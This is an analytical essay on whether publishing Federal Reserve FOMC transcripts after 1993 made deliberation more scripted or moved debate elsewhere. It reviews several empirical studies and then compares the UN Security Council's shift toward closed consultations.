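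Meade and Stasavage used these codes to test whether publication discouraged disagreement, as it can in their model. They left out 1993 and estimated how likely members were to disagree aloud with Greenspan before and after that year, allowing for the state of the economy and the Fed's own inflation forecasts. Members were less likely to disagree after 1993. In a 2004 version of the paper, they had found the same for both the interest rate and the bias.

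The Fed published members' votes throughout the period, so the release of transcripts gave members no new reason to vote differently. As a check, Meade and Stasavage also looked for a change in voting and found none. But Meade's table implies only about 55 formal dissents among 732 votes over nine years, so a modest change would be hard to detect.

Meade and Stasavage also found that members became less likely to speak against a proposal and then vote for it. This adds little, because such switches must become rarer if members voice less dissent but vote the same way. The finding fits Fehrler and Hughes's prediction that members avoid changing their minds in public, but it fits caution about speaking up equally well.

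The corrected table implies about 180 voiced disagreements over the interest rate in nine years, or about 20 a year, so the evidence for a decline rests on small numbers. Meade and Stasavage still suggested in 2008 that publication may have let Greenspan's views dominate policy, and they mentioned the complaint that American interest rates had stayed too low for too long. This is speculation, because their data end in 1997, years before the low rates in question.

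### Measuring what members talked about

Meade's codes record little about the discussion beyond whether a member agreed with the chairman. Hansen and colleagues wanted to measure changes in the whole conversation, so they analyzed the 26,645 statements that FOMC members and staff made in the economic and policy discussions under Greenspan. They counted words, statements, questions and numbers, and used a program to estimate what each member was talking about.

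The researchers used a form of topic modelling called latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA). They chose the number of topics, in this case 40, but not what the topics were. The program looks for words that tend to appear in the same statements and builds each topic as a list of weighted words. One list gives high weights to "inflat" (the stem of "inflation" and related words), "CPI" and "core", so the researchers call it the inflation topic, though these labels play no part in the calculations. A word can belong to several topics, which matters for a word like "growth" that members use about both wages and the economy. The program also estimates how each member divided their remarks among the topics at each meeting.

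Before running the program, the researchers joined phrases such as "labor market" into single terms, reduced related words to a common stem, and removed words that were too common or too rare to be informative. This left 8,206 terms. The number of topics is a matter of judgement. An earlier draft used 50, according to Hansen, McMahon and Prat's 2015 article for general readers, *Greater transparency at the Fed has led to better informed, though sterile*.

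Many topics have nothing to do with disagreement over policy. Reserve Bank presidents, for example, report on their regional economies at every meeting, whatever they think about interest rates. Hansen and colleagues therefore used Meade's codes to find the topics that best predicted disagreement with Greenspan. They kept 12 topics for the economic discussion and 10 for the policy discussion, about a third of the talk in each. From these they calculated how narrow a member's range of topics was, how closely the member's mix of topics matched the committee's average, and how likely a member with that mix was to agree with Greenspan.

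### What changed after November 1993

Hansen and colleagues took the 19 members serving in November 1993 and compared each member's remarks in the four years before that month with the same member's remarks in the four years after. The table gives the average change per member per meeting.

| Measure | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +9.5% (borderline) | +29.9% |
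| Statements | −10.0% (may be chance) | −15.7% |
| Questions | −2.5% (may be chance) | −29.4% |
| Numbers cited | +53.2% | +44.6% |

In the policy discussion, these percentages mean that the average member went from about 310 words in just over six statements to about 400 words in just over five, so the average statement grew by half, from about 49 words to 75. The average number of questions fell from about 1.4 to 1. Members seem to have replaced some of their conversation with prepared speeches. Meade and Stasavage also found that frequent interruptions and "off the cuff" remarks in the transcripts gave way to prepared statements. The change was smaller in the economic discussion, where members had always come with something prepared, although they cited many more numbers there too.

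The evidence that members disagreed less is weaker than the evidence that meetings became less conversational. If members had disagreed less, their estimated chance of agreeing with Greenspan should have risen, but on average it fell by a statistically insignificant 1.3%. Hansen and colleagues used three measures of how similar members' topics were. In the policy discussion, one measure fell by 8.8%, meaning that members' topics became less alike, and the other two hardly changed. These results do not match Meade and Stasavage's for the same years, possibly because Meade and Stasavage's data include members who joined or left during the period, or because a mix of topics is only a rough guide to whether someone disagrees.

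### Newcomers and veterans

A change in members' average behaviour could be due to publication or to anything else that changed at the time. Hansen and colleagues therefore measured how much more newcomers' behaviour changed than veterans' did, because career concerns are predicted to be stronger in newcomers. This comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced all members equally at a given meeting, such as news about the economy.

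The measure of experience was the number of years a member had worked anywhere in the Fed. Donald Kohn, for example, had spent more than 30 years there before he joined the Committee in 2002. This is crude for someone like the academic economist Alan Blinder, who had never worked at the Fed but was already well known when he arrived in 1994. Comparing members with their own usual behaviour partly deals with this, and Blinder joined too late to be one of the 19 anyway.

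The researchers also checked whether newcomers had already been diverging from veterans. They ran the same comparison on meetings from 1988 to October 1993, as if the change had happened in October 1990, when nothing relevant occurred. An effect of publication should appear at the true date and not at the false one. The table shows both results. Each figure is the extra change among newcomers, compared with colleagues who had 20 more years of experience, as a percentage of the average before the date tested. Figures in brackets could easily be due to chance.

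| Discussion | Measure | True date, November 1993 | False date, October 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Numbers cited | +48.1% | (+47.5%) |
| Economic | Share of talk about data | +24.3% | (−17.5%) |
| Economic | Similarity to the committee's topics | −7.0% | (+2.9%) |
| Policy | Words | (+17.3%) | +53.8% |
| Policy | Statements | −33.7% | (−18.7%) |
| Policy | Questions | −52.1% | (−24.3%) |
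| Policy | Numbers cited | +77.8% | (−27.4%) |
| Policy | Narrowness of topics | +8.9% | (−4.0%) |
| Policy | Similarity to the committee's topics | +5.5% | (−1.2%) |
| Policy | Estimated chance of agreeing with Greenspan | +3.5% | (−0.1%) |

In the economic discussion after 1993, newcomers talked more about data than veterans did and raised topics that their colleagues did not, which Hansen and colleagues interpret as the discipline effect. In the policy discussion, newcomers spoke less often, asked fewer questions, kept to a narrower range of topics and sounded more like their colleagues, which the researchers interpret as the conformity effect. They quote Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, who said that "a young, career-oriented President who's got a family to feed" tends to oppose the governors less strongly.

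The result for numbers in the economic discussion deserves less trust than the others. The estimate for the false date is almost as large as the one for the true date, and a repeat of the test with more members still gave 38.4% for the false date. Hansen and colleagues call this noise because neither estimate was statistically significant. But such an imprecise estimate can't rule out that newcomers were already starting to cite more numbers than veterans before 1993. Talk about data and numbers in the policy discussion are stronger evidence for the discipline effect, because the false date gives negative figures for both.

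The evidence that newcomers disagreed less with Greenspan is also fragile. When Hansen and colleagues used Meade's hand-coded disagreements instead of their own topic-based estimate, the difference between newcomers and veterans was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. It was also insignificant when they used 70 topics, the number that best fitted the transcripts. The evidence that newcomers took less part in the back-and-forth is stronger, because it comes from counts of statements and questions, which don't depend on the choice of topics.

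### Did preparation outweigh conformity?

If newcomers prepared more but also held back more, their colleagues might have learned either more or less from them. Hansen and colleagues tried to find out which by measuring influence with a method related to PageRank, an algorithm that ranks web pages by giving more weight to links from important pages. A member scores highly if the topics he or she raises turn up later in the remarks of colleagues who also score highly. One version follows topics from the economic discussion into the policy discussion at the same meeting, and another follows them from one meeting's policy discussion to the next.

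After 1993, newcomers' influence rose relative to veterans' by 1.8% to 6.7% within meetings and 0.8% to 5.5% across meetings, depending on the measure of similarity. Newcomers' influence on Greenspan rose by 1.6% to 12.4% across meetings. Within meetings, only one of the three measures showed a rise in their influence on him, and that one was borderline. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the discipline effect was at least as strong as the conformity effect, but add that this does not prove monetary policy improved.

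The score does not separate persuasion from resemblance, though. Economic conditions usually change slowly, so the Committee probably discusses similar topics from one meeting to the next. If so, a newcomer who repeats Greenspan's topics at one meeting will also match what he says at the next, and this conformity will raise the score as if the newcomer had influenced him. The largest increase, 12.4%, came from the similarity measure that also gave the only significant evidence that newcomers sounded more like their colleagues in the policy discussion.

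This problem matters less for influence within a meeting. That score starts from the economic discussion, where newcomers had become less like their colleagues, so imitation is less likely to explain the increases in it. Those increases are small, however. Newcomers may well have contributed more information than they withheld, but the evidence from the influence scores is too weak to establish this.

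### Other studies of the transcripts

Political scientists Joseph Gardner and John Woolley asked whether Fed officials reasoned less once they knew that outsiders would read their words. *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations* (2017) describes how they compiled a dictionary of words and phrases that people use when giving reasons, then counted the sentences containing them in every transcript from 1978 to 2007. These made up 14.3% of sentences before publication and 18.6% after.

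The rise in reasoning began when Greenspan became chairman in August 1987, six years before members had to worry about transcripts, so publication may not explain it. Gardner and Woolley controlled for who was chairman, economic conditions, how long members had served, how much they disagreed and how equally they took part, and found that publication had no significant effect on the amount of reasoning. Publication immediately affected members' use of contractions, a sign of informal speech, but that effect mostly faded.

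Gardner and Woolley's result is compatible with much of what Hansen and colleagues found. A meeting where members read out carefully argued speeches would score well on Gardner and Woolley's measure even if nobody asked a question or responded to anyone else.

The two studies are harder to reconcile on how much members interacted. Gardner and Woolley found no change in how often the speaker changed or members addressed each other by name. Yet Hansen and colleagues cite the same research as showing fewer speakers per 100 words during the years they studied. Both could be true if the decline was gradual, or if changes in membership and economic conditions explain it.

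Gardner and Woolley also doubt that Meade and Stasavage showed a harmful effect. They point out that members seldom disagreed with Greenspan even before 1993, that the decline in disagreement was small, and that the new members were more moderate. Greenspan may also have worked harder to win agreement.

Michael Egesdal, Michael Gill and Martin Rotemberg compared the transcripts with the official summaries of the same meetings, which the Fed had always published. In *How Much Information Should Central Banks Share?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2015), they report that the language of the two became much more alike after the change. Either the summaries had become more accurate because readers would eventually be able to check them, or members had begun to talk more like the summaries. The researchers developed a method to separate these possibilities and attribute most of the change to how members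 spoke. They also used dictionaries of economics to check that members' meaning had changed, not only their wording.

Comparing the transcripts with the summaries has an advantage over studying the transcripts alone, because a change in the economy cannot easily explain why the two grew closer. If a recession made everyone talk about unemployment, the word would become more common in both documents.

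But almost all of the convergence came from a few words. Members used "growth", "market" and "inflation" more often and "think" much less often. A member reading from a script has less need to say "I think", but an editor tidying the transcript might also remove it. Egesdal and colleagues reject changes in transcription as an explanation, arguing that they contradict the historical record. Yet staff have lightly edited the transcripts since 1994. This problem doesn't affect Hansen and colleagues' topics, because they dropped "think" before running the program on the ground that it appears almost everywhere.

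Acosta (2015), in the Federal Reserve discussion paper *FOMC Responses to Calls for Transparency*, applied another automated method to the transcripts, latent semantic indexing, which reduces a large table of word counts to the few patterns that account for most of the variation. Hansen and colleagues group his work with the studies that compare average behaviour before and after 1993. Such studies cannot separate the effect of publication from the effects of other changes in the same years.

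### What else could explain the change?

Editing could affect measures other than the use of "think". If staff removed brief interjections from the later transcripts, the number of statements and questions would fall even if members spoke exactly as before. The count of numbers might also change, because Hansen and colleagues counted only figures written as digits. If a later transcriber wrote "3" where a predecessor had written "three", members would appear to use more numbers.

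Editing can't explain everything. Removing interjections would not make members speak 30% more words in the policy discussion, nor would it produce different changes for newcomers and veterans unless newcomers had made more of the removed remarks. Editing may have exaggerated the 15.7% fall in statements and the 29.4% fall in questions, but it is less likely to have distorted the comparison of newcomers with veterans.

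New appointments are a weaker explanation for the results of Hansen and colleagues. President Clinton appointed governors with more academic backgrounds, including Blinder and Janet Yellen in 1994, who may have made meetings more technical. Hansen and colleagues left such new arrivals out of their main comparison. Including them, or allowing for the number of members with doctorates at each meeting, made little difference to the comparison of newcomers with veterans. Existing members may still have changed their style in response to their new colleagues. They may also have responded to the economist John Taylor's 1993 formula for setting interest rates, which was spreading among central banks at the time. These influences matter most for the average changes. They would distort the comparison between newcomers and veterans only if newcomers responded to them faster.

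The business cycle is another possible cause. There was a recession in the years before the change but not in the years after, and people tend to disagree about different things in bad times than in good. Hansen and colleagues found that the topics members discussed varied with the economy and showed no obvious break in 1993. Meade and Stasavage allowed for economic conditions when they estimated the fall in disagreement, but statistics cannot capture everything members knew about the economy at the time. Comparing newcomers with veterans at the same meeting avoids much of this problem, since both faced the same economy.

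Greenspan's growing reputation is the hardest rival explanation to dismiss. He had been chairman for six years in 1993 and ten by 1997, and members might have become less willing to challenge him even if the transcripts had stayed private. Meade and Stasavage could reply that his authority should have reduced formal dissents too, and they found no such fall, but their data include too few dissents for this to be a strong reply. Comparing newcomers with veterans does not fully solve the problem either, because newcomers may have been more in awe of him.

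Hansen and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. Their results became stronger when they dropped every governor except the chairman, reasoning that he had most sway over the colleagues who worked in his building. The results also became stronger when they left out the four members who had learned of the transcripts early. Greenspan's standing could explain why newcomers became quieter in the policy discussion, but not why members cited more figures and newcomers brought more varied topics to the economic discussion, where he said little. The objection therefore weakens the evidence that publication made people conform more than the evidence that it made them prepare.

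### Did members give better advice?

Less lively meetings can still produce good decisions. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, draft of January 2026) fits a mathematical model to FOMC deliberations from 1970 to 2008 to estimate whether members' recommendations improved. A simple before-and-after comparison in the paper also shows less dissent on average once members knew about the transcripts, which supports Meade and Stasavage. The model is meant to explain why dissent fell and what was lost as a result.

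In the model, the economy is either in a boom, when interest rates should be high, or in a recession, when they should be low. Each member receives imperfect information about which it is, and some receive better information than others. Some members worry more about keeping rates too low in a boom, and others about keeping them too high in a recession. Outsiders judge whether each member is an expert who always knows the right answer. Before 1993 they see only the Committee's decision, and afterwards they see each member's recommendation.

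The researchers first use members' recommendations to estimate how well informed each member was. The change of rules then helps them separate members' leanings from their concern for reputation, because leanings and information should stay the same when the rules change. They estimate that the typical governor cares more about reputation than the typical president. Hansen and colleagues infer the opposite from their stronger results for presidents, and suggest that presidents answer to more people because they also report to their own banks' boards.

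Iaryczower and colleagues found that concern for reputation made members more likely to be right in recessions and less likely to be right in booms. The effect was small while deliberations were secret and substantial once members expected publication. Across booms and recessions together, members gave correct recommendations more often under publication, mainly because those who wanted to look like unbiased experts suppressed their own leanings. This gain outweighed the harm done when members went along with each other or, to look well informed, contradicted what outsiders expected.

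This overall conclusion depends on how often recessions and booms occur and how much mistakes in each matter. Recessions, in the model's broad sense, were more common in the data, and Iaryczower and colleagues count mistakes in the two as equally bad. Secrecy did better in booms, so someone who thinks letting inflation rise is worse than prolonging a slump could reach the opposite conclusion from the same estimates.

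The model also assumes more secrecy before 1993 than there was. Its outsiders see only the Committee's decision, but the Fed already published members' votes. The model treats a member's competence as fixed, because the researchers think the large staffs behind governors and presidents make individual effort less important, and so it leaves out the discipline effect. If Hansen and colleagues are right that publication made members prepare more, that would be an additional benefit.

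When regional economies diverged, publication led members to conform less and make worse recommendations. Reserve Bank presidents responded more strongly to conditions in their own districts once they knew that outsiders would read what they said. In the model, larger differences between regions did not affect the Committee's errors under secrecy but increased them under publication.

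## Did the Fed's real debate move to meetings without a transcript?

Members could have become more scripted and more deferential in the recorded meeting without having the missing debate anywhere else. The claim that the debate moved also needs evidence that members argued in places with no transcript, and did so more after 1993 than before.

Greenspan predicted such a move in 1993, when Congress was pressing for fuller records. Swank and colleagues quote him as saying that publication would lead to "one-on-one pre-meeting discussions", with members "merely announcing already agreed-upon positions" in the meeting. Otherwise, he said, each member would arrive with "a final position not subject to the views of others". A Reserve Bank president who writes a speech alone and reads it out in Washington has skipped the debate rather than moved it to another meeting. The longer statements and fewer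 questions in the transcripts after 1993 fit both outcomes equally well.

Greenspan was also arguing against a much harsher rule, which would have required publication after 60 days instead of the five years the Fed adopted, so he had good reason to describe the consequences as bad.

### The chairman's visits and the Monday meeting

Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, described Greenspan's routine before FOMC meetings in his 2004 memoir, *A Term at the Fed*, in a passage that Hansen and colleagues quote. When Meyer joined the Fed, Greenspan's assistant would make an appointment with each governor in the week before each meeting. The chairman then came to the governor's office and explained his view of the economy and which way he was leaning on interest rates. Meyer thought Greenspan did this to make sure he had the votes.

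After a while Greenspan gave up these visits and instead used the Board's regular Monday meeting, the day before the FOMC met, to tell the governors where he was leaning. Meyer wrote that the governors questioned each other there in "a much truer give-and-take" than at the FOMC meeting the next day, where members gave "prepackaged presentations". The presidents took no part in the visits or the Monday meetings.

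On the visits, Greenspan mainly announced his view and counted votes, which a chairman needs to do whether or not anyone publishes a transcript. The Monday meetings were closer to the pre-meeting in Swank and colleagues' model, because governors debated there without the presidents. But Greenspan switched from the visits to the Monday meetings some time after 1996, and the rule on transcripts had not changed, so he must have had some other reason.

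Alice Rivlin, vice chair of the Board from 1996 to 1999, remembered the Monday meeting a little differently. In Bailey and Schonhardt-Bailey's interviews with former officials, *In Their Own Words* (2011), she described it as a weekly staff briefing, held whether or not an FOMC meeting was coming. Governors could talk about the economy there, but they "weren't explicitly talking about" what to do at the next FOMC meeting. Meyer says Greenspan used the Monday meeting to signal his policy preference. Both may be right, since Rivlin left three years before Meyer and the practice may have changed after she left.

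Rivlin also said that the governors were "interacting all the time", over lunch, at meetings on other business and in the corridor. By the time the FOMC met, she knew what the other governors thought, and she went mainly to hear the presidents report on their regions. A great deal of discussion among governors therefore went untranscribed in the late 1990s. But she attributed this to the governors working in the same building and having other matters to settle together, which was just as true in the 1980s.

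Alan Blinder, her predecessor as vice chair, told the same interviewers that deliberating under Greenspan meant trying to persuade him, and that the Committee would move if and only if he was persuaded. Blinder has also written that, towards the end of Greenspan's chairmanship, members looked over drafts of the Committee's public statement before the meeting.

Meyer did link the scripting of remarks to the transcripts. He had heard that members spoke more spontaneously until they knew that people would read their remarks five years later, and that they then began to write them out. He soon wrote out his own. His account of the years before he arrived is hearsay, and it explains only the scripts. He does not attribute the start of the visits or the Monday debates to the transcripts in any passage that Swank and colleagues or Hansen and colleagues quote.

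### Governors and presidents after 1993

If the debate moved to conversations among governors, their disagreements should have disappeared from the record faster than those of the Reserve Bank presidents. Both groups worked under the same chairman, faced the same economy and expected the same transcripts, but only the governors could settle matters at their Monday meetings.

Swank and colleagues tested this using Meade's codes for members' remarks and votes. They compared the 32 meetings of 1989–92 with the 32 of 1994–97 and counted only members who had a vote at the time. The table gives their figures for governors. The presidents' figures are the totals minus the governors' figures.

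| Type of dissent | Group | 1989–92 | 1994–97 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voiced in discussion | Governors | 17 | 5 | −71% |
| Voiced in discussion | Presidents | 31 | 22 | −29% |
| Formal vote | Governors | 16 | 2 | −88% |
| Formal vote | Presidents | 19 | 11 | −42% |
| Voiced, then voted with the chair | Governors | 9 | 3 | −67% |
| Voiced, then voted with the chair | Presidents | 18 | 13 | −28% |

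As the pre-meeting theory predicts, governors almost stopped disagreeing with Greenspan, both aloud and in their votes, while presidents still disagreed, but less often. Swank and colleagues also argue, in their 2007 version, that the theory explains the scripts better than herding does. If members were mainly copying whoever spoke first, they would have had little use for statements written in advance, yet after 1993 they brought more of them. This is a fair point against herding, but members who wanted to look good to future readers would also have written out their remarks, with or without a pre-meeting.

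The presidents' voiced dissents fell by 29% even though presidents took no part in the pre-meetings, so something other than the pre-meetings must explain that part of the decline. If the governors' dissents had fallen in the same proportion, governors would have voiced about 12 in 1994–97 instead of 5, and cast about 9 dissenting votes instead of 2. The evidence that something extra happened to the governors is therefore a difference of about seven voiced dissents and seven dissenting votes over four years.

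Chance could produce a gap of that size. If the two groups had the same underlying decline, the probability of a difference this large would be about 0.19 for voiced dissents and 0.09 for votes, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts. These figures overstate the evidence, because the test treats each dissent as independent, and a member who dissents at one meeting often does so at the next. The Board has only seven seats, so the departure of one or two persistent dissenters could change the governors' figures substantially. Meyer, who joined in 1996, never dissented.

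### Why governors might have stopped dissenting anyway

Transcripts don't easily explain the fall in dissenting votes, because the Fed published members' votes throughout these years. In 1989–92 governors voted against Greenspan 16 times, although their votes would soon be public. Governors who were willing to do that had little more to fear from a transcript that would appear five years later. The transcripts could have reduced dissenting votes indirectly, if governors began meeting beforehand to protect the record of their discussion and then agreed more often as a result, but there is no direct evidence of this.

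The raw count of dissenting votes fell from 35 to 13, but Meade and Stasavage found no change in voting, perhaps because they controlled for the state of the economy.

Swank and colleagues did not think that policy decisions had become easier after 1993, leaving less to disagree about, for three reasons. They counted ten changes in the federal funds rate in 1994–97 and only five in 1989–92. The Committee departed from the bias it had adopted at the previous meeting eight times in the later period and five times in the earlier one. The funds rate was also outside the range suggested by versions of John Taylor's formula in 12 quarters after 1993 and 7 before with various measures of the output gap, and in 3 quarters after and 2 before with various measures of inflation.

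The first of these comparisons is misleading. The funds rate fell from almost 10% in early 1989 to 3% in late 1992, and the Fed normally moved it by a quarter or half a point at a time, so it must have changed far more than five times. The count probably leaves out the many changes Greenspan made between meetings, using discretion the Committee had given him. The comparison with Taylor's formula shows how far the Fed was from a particular rule, not how hard its members found the decision. The later period also included seven rate increases, some of them unpopular with the Clinton administration, and political pressure gives a central bank a separate reason to appear united.

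Greenspan's growing authority could also explain the pattern, and it would have most affected governors, who worked in his building. In *Changing Governance Practices Seem to Have Reduced the Diversity of Views* (2024), Jeffrey Lacker, a former president of the Richmond Fed, reports that governors dissented 63 times between 1980 and 1989, or about six times a year. They dissented four times a year in 1989–92 and once every two years in 1994–97. The decline therefore seems to have begun before anyone expected the transcripts to be published, although it was much steeper afterwards.

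Lacker counted only two dissents by governors between 1995 and his talk in April 2024. Greenspan retired in 2006, so his personal authority cannot directly explain why dissents stayed rare after that. Governors may have kept a habit, formed under him, of supporting the chair, or they may have continued to settle their differences in private. Governors have since broken with the chair under the same transcript rule. Michelle Bowman dissented in September 2024, and she and Christopher Waller both dissented in July 2025.

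Presidents have dissented freely under that rule. Lacker's figures show about one dissent per meeting from 2010 to 2013, during the disputes that followed the financial crisis, compared with 1.1 in 1989–92. Publication evidently does not stop members from disagreeing in public when they feel strongly enough.

### Rules against meeting in advance

Hansen and colleagues doubt that the Committee makes its decisions outside its transcribed meetings. The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 requires many federal bodies to announce their meetings and hold them in public. The FOMC is not bound by the Act, but its policy is to follow the rules closely, except that it keeps its meetings closed. Those rules forbid a pre-meeting of the whole Committee. Staff and former members told the researchers that the Committee took this seriously. The transcripts support this account, since they show members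 spending time on how to notify the public that they had decided to start a meeting a day early.

But the rule still allows a lot of discussion before meetings. Hansen and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out conversations between two members, and they cite Meyer's account of the chairman's visits. A chairman who sees six governors one at a time never assembles the Committee. The Monday meeting was a meeting of the Board, a separate body whose seven members hold a majority of the FOMC's 12 votes when no seat is vacant. The Sunshine Act dates from 1976, so it limited pre-meetings in the same way before and after 1993. The Act makes it less likely that the Committee as a whole moved its debate, but it does not show whether the governors did.

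The statistical reply from Hansen and colleagues, that their results became stronger when they excluded every governor except Greenspan, has a similar limit. It is good evidence that the governors' private talks did not produce the changes in speech, because the presidents, who were not part of those talks, changed too. But because the test leaves out almost all the governors, it can't show that their own debate stayed in the transcribed meetings.

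Hansen and colleagues also report a change in the Committee's conference calls, which they left out of their main analysis. The Committee held 35 calls during the eight years they studied, 27 before November 1993 and 8 afterwards. Five of the earlier calls, all in October 1993, dealt with the congressional inquiry into the transcripts. Calls that dealt with monetary policy fell from 16 to 5. A reduced need for calls would explain this decline more simply than a retreat from recorded discussion, though staff did transcribe many of the calls. From 1994 the Fed made nearly all its rate changes at scheduled meetings, whereas it had often cut rates between meetings during the recession and slow recovery of the early 1990s.

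### Was the debate in the room before 1993?

The main witnesses cannot establish that the debate moved in 1993, because they all joined the Board later, Blinder in 1994 and Meyer and Rivlin in 1996. They can describe what Greenspan and the governors did after the change, but not whether Greenspan, Volcker or Burns had done the same before it. Meyer's detail about the appointments suggests a way to check. If Greenspan's assistant arranged the visits, the chairman's diaries from 1987 to 1993 should show whether he was already making them when members thought their meetings were private.

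The evidence about the earlier meetings is mixed. *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (University of Texas at Austin, 2025) describes research on transcripts from the decades before members expected publication. Officials often came to meetings with very different views about what to do, even when they agreed on the economic forecast, and in many meetings they proposed two or more policies. Any private talks beforehand had evidently not produced a common position. Stephen Axilrod, the senior staff official under Volcker, also recalled that members worked out the wording of the Committee's instructions to its New York traders during the meeting, not in advance.

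But members could arrive with different views and still not be open to persuasion. Lee Hoskins, president of the Cleveland Fed from 1987 to 1991, said that his position was fixed before the meeting about 70% of the time. He left before anyone on the Committee had reason to think about people reading the transcripts. Axilrod thought that members could usually guess the outcome beforehand from what everyone had said at previous meetings. Blinder said that in his own time, after the change, the vote was almost 100% predictable. The two percentages can't show a trend, because Hoskins was describing his own position and Blinder the Committee's decision, but neither account suggests that the Committee usually made its decision during the meeting.

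Several officials told Bailey and Schonhardt-Bailey that persuasion took place over a series of meetings. Blinder would argue a point at one meeting in the hope that it would sink in by the next or the one after. Lawrence Lindsey, a governor from 1991 to 1997 who served both before and after the change, also thought of discussion mainly as a way to influence future decisions. Donald Kohn, who was the Committee's secretary before he became a governor, could not remember being talked out of his view on rates at a meeting, but he often reconsidered it afterwards. This kind of debate is slow, but it happens on the record and could continue under publication.

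Members also differed in how much they prepared. William Poole, president of the St. Louis Fed from 1998 to 2008, came to meetings with at most a few scribbled notes, listened to the others and sometimes changed his mind. He did this knowing that the Fed would eventually publish everything he said. He believed that Greenspan, by contrast, almost always knew the result he wanted, and that the discussion did not affect him.

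According to Kohn, the formal meeting became more important from the spring of 2008. The Committee had almost run out of room to cut interest rates and had to decide on measures it had never tried, such as ways to manage the securities it had bought. He said that members came with more open minds and that the discussion had more influence on the decision, because the Committee was on "tougher ground". The Fed has since published the transcripts of those meetings, as the participants expected.

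## Why does the Security Council negotiate in a room where no record is kept?

The UN has published verbatim records of the Security Council's public meetings since 1946, so the Council's behaviour can't be compared before and after publication, as the FOMC's can. The Council's history shows how members came to rely on closed consultations and who objected, but it is weaker evidence on whether publicity caused the shift.

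### From the president's office to the Consultations Room

Rule 48 of the Provisional Rules of Procedure requires the Council to meet in public unless it decides otherwise. Reid (1999), who studied the consultations for the Global Policy Forum, a group that monitored the UN, explains that the founders wanted to break with the secret diplomacy of the past. When delegates debated the rules in 1946, Norway's representative seems to have warned that a Council without closed meetings would hold informal ones instead, which would be even more secret.

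The warning, which Reid calls prophetic, doesn't quite fit what happened. Rule 48 allows the Council to close a formal meeting, and the chart in *Security Council meetings and other proceedings, 1946-2022*, from The Procedure of the UN Security Council, lists formal meetings with private segments as early as 1953 and 1956. Members could keep the public out within the rules, yet they still preferred to meet informally.

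The Council had only 11 members until 1966, and they could fit into the Council president's office for a short talk, as Sievers and Daws describe. They used a small conference room for longer talks, and also met at one another's missions, the offices that countries keep at the UN. Japan proposed the dedicated Consultations Room that opened in 1978, and West Germany paid for it. Reid cites two historians of the Council, Sydney Bailey and Sam Daws, who thought this convenient space turned an irregular habit into an institution. But Security Council Report (2007), an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, found that members used the room heavily only from the 1990s, so the room alone can't explain the change.

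According to Security Council Report, the Council did most of its business in public for its first four decades, though it often had little to do. Reid counts 238 uses of the veto between 1946 and 1990, and the five permanent members did not begin regular talks among themselves until 1987. After the Cold War the Council began meeting almost continuously instead of occasionally, and the number of resolutions it adopted each year rose from 20 in 1989 to 93 in 1993.

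By then members routinely worked out the text of a resolution in the Consultations Room, sometimes over several sessions of several hours each. They then walked next door to the chamber, where they read prepared statements and voted in a formal meeting that rarely lasted more than an hour. Non-members who spoke in the chamber were therefore addressing governments that had already decided.

In 1994 France's representative complained that informal meetings were not real Council meetings and had no official existence, yet "it is in these meetings that all the Council's work is carried out". This was an exaggeration, since members still voted in the chamber, but France was a permanent member and attended every one of the informal meetings.

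Reid notes that UN staff keep confidential minutes of consultations and that delegations take their own notes, even though there is no official record. Loie Feuerle, who wrote the first academic study of consultations in the mid-1980s, heard that some delegations had apparently recorded them. One of her sources thought that even note-taking by the Council president might stop members from speaking freely. Consultations still lack a text that members accept as accurate and that outsiders may one day read.

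### Counting the meetings

Nobody knows how often members consulted during most of the Cold War. The chart in *The Procedure of the UN Security Council* shows consultations only from 1988, because earlier records are unreliable. The table gives figures for some of the years since then.

| Year | Formal meetings | Consultations | Consultations per formal meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 55 | 62 | 1.13 |
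| 1993 | 171 | 252 | 1.47 |
| 1994 | 165 | 273 | 1.65 |
| 1997 | 123 | 229 | 1.86 |
| 2006 | 272 | 193 | 0.71 |
| 2024 | 303 | 123 | 0.41 |
| 2025 | 255 | 115 | 0.45 |

The figures up to 1997 are Reid's, from UN data, and those for 2006 come from Security Council Report. Colombia's representative gave the 2025 figures when presenting the Council's annual report, as summarised in the United Nations' *General Assembly Urges Deeper Analysis of Inaction in Security Council Annual Report* (2026). Slovenia counted 558 formal meetings and 238 consultations during its 2024–2025 term as an elected member, according to Building Trust's *Highlights of Slovenia's activities in the UN Security Council in December 2025*. The 2024 figures are Slovenia's totals minus the 2025 figures, and may be off by one or two if Slovenia counted differently.

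Some of the older numbers are also uncertain. Security Council Report gives 153 formal meetings for 1993, not 171, and the 1994 figure for consultations is an estimate because that year's records are incomplete. Meeting counts also ignore length, so a ten-minute vote counts the same as an all-day debate. Members spent 355 hours in 191 formal and informal meetings in the first half of 2025, compared with 358.5 hours in 214 meetings in the same period of 2024, according to Security Council Report's *August 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The average meeting grew from about 1 hour 40 minutes to about 1 hour 50.

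These uncertainties are small compared with the main trend. The number of consultations peaked around 1994 and has since more than halved, while formal meetings have increased. The Council set a record for public meetings in 2017, according to Security Council Report's *Security Council Statistics*, and the United Nations' *Highlights of Security Council Practice 2024* describes 2024 as the year with the most meetings so far. France's complaint that everything happened in consultations dates from the peak, as does most of the criticism of secrecy in Reid's study, which came out before the trend reversed.

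### The case for privacy and the case against it

Supporters of consultations told Reid that members compromise more easily in private. In private talks, the sponsors of a draft learn what each permanent member can accept, so they are less likely to provoke a veto or to weaken the text for fear of one. Supporters cited the surge in resolutions in the early 1990s as proof that the method worked.

But the end of the Cold War could have produced both the agreement and the consultations. Consultations have not prevented disagreement since then. Members adopted 70% of resolutions unanimously in 2023 and 65% in 2024, according to the United Nations, and 61% in 2025, according to Security Council Report's *Annual Report 2025*. They held more than a hundred consultations a year in 2024 and 2025. Privacy doesn't make governments want a deal, though it may help those that already do.

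Many governments outside the Council also accept the need for privacy. The United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council* (2026) is an automatic transcript of the Council's annual debate on its working methods that August. Austria and Egypt, neither of them members at the time, defended closed meetings, and Kyrgyzstan said that members should make more use of informal formats to find common ground. France said that the Council had to keep closed meetings as a place for candid dialogue. This is compatible with its 1994 complaint about consultations, when it wanted more public debate alongside the private talks.

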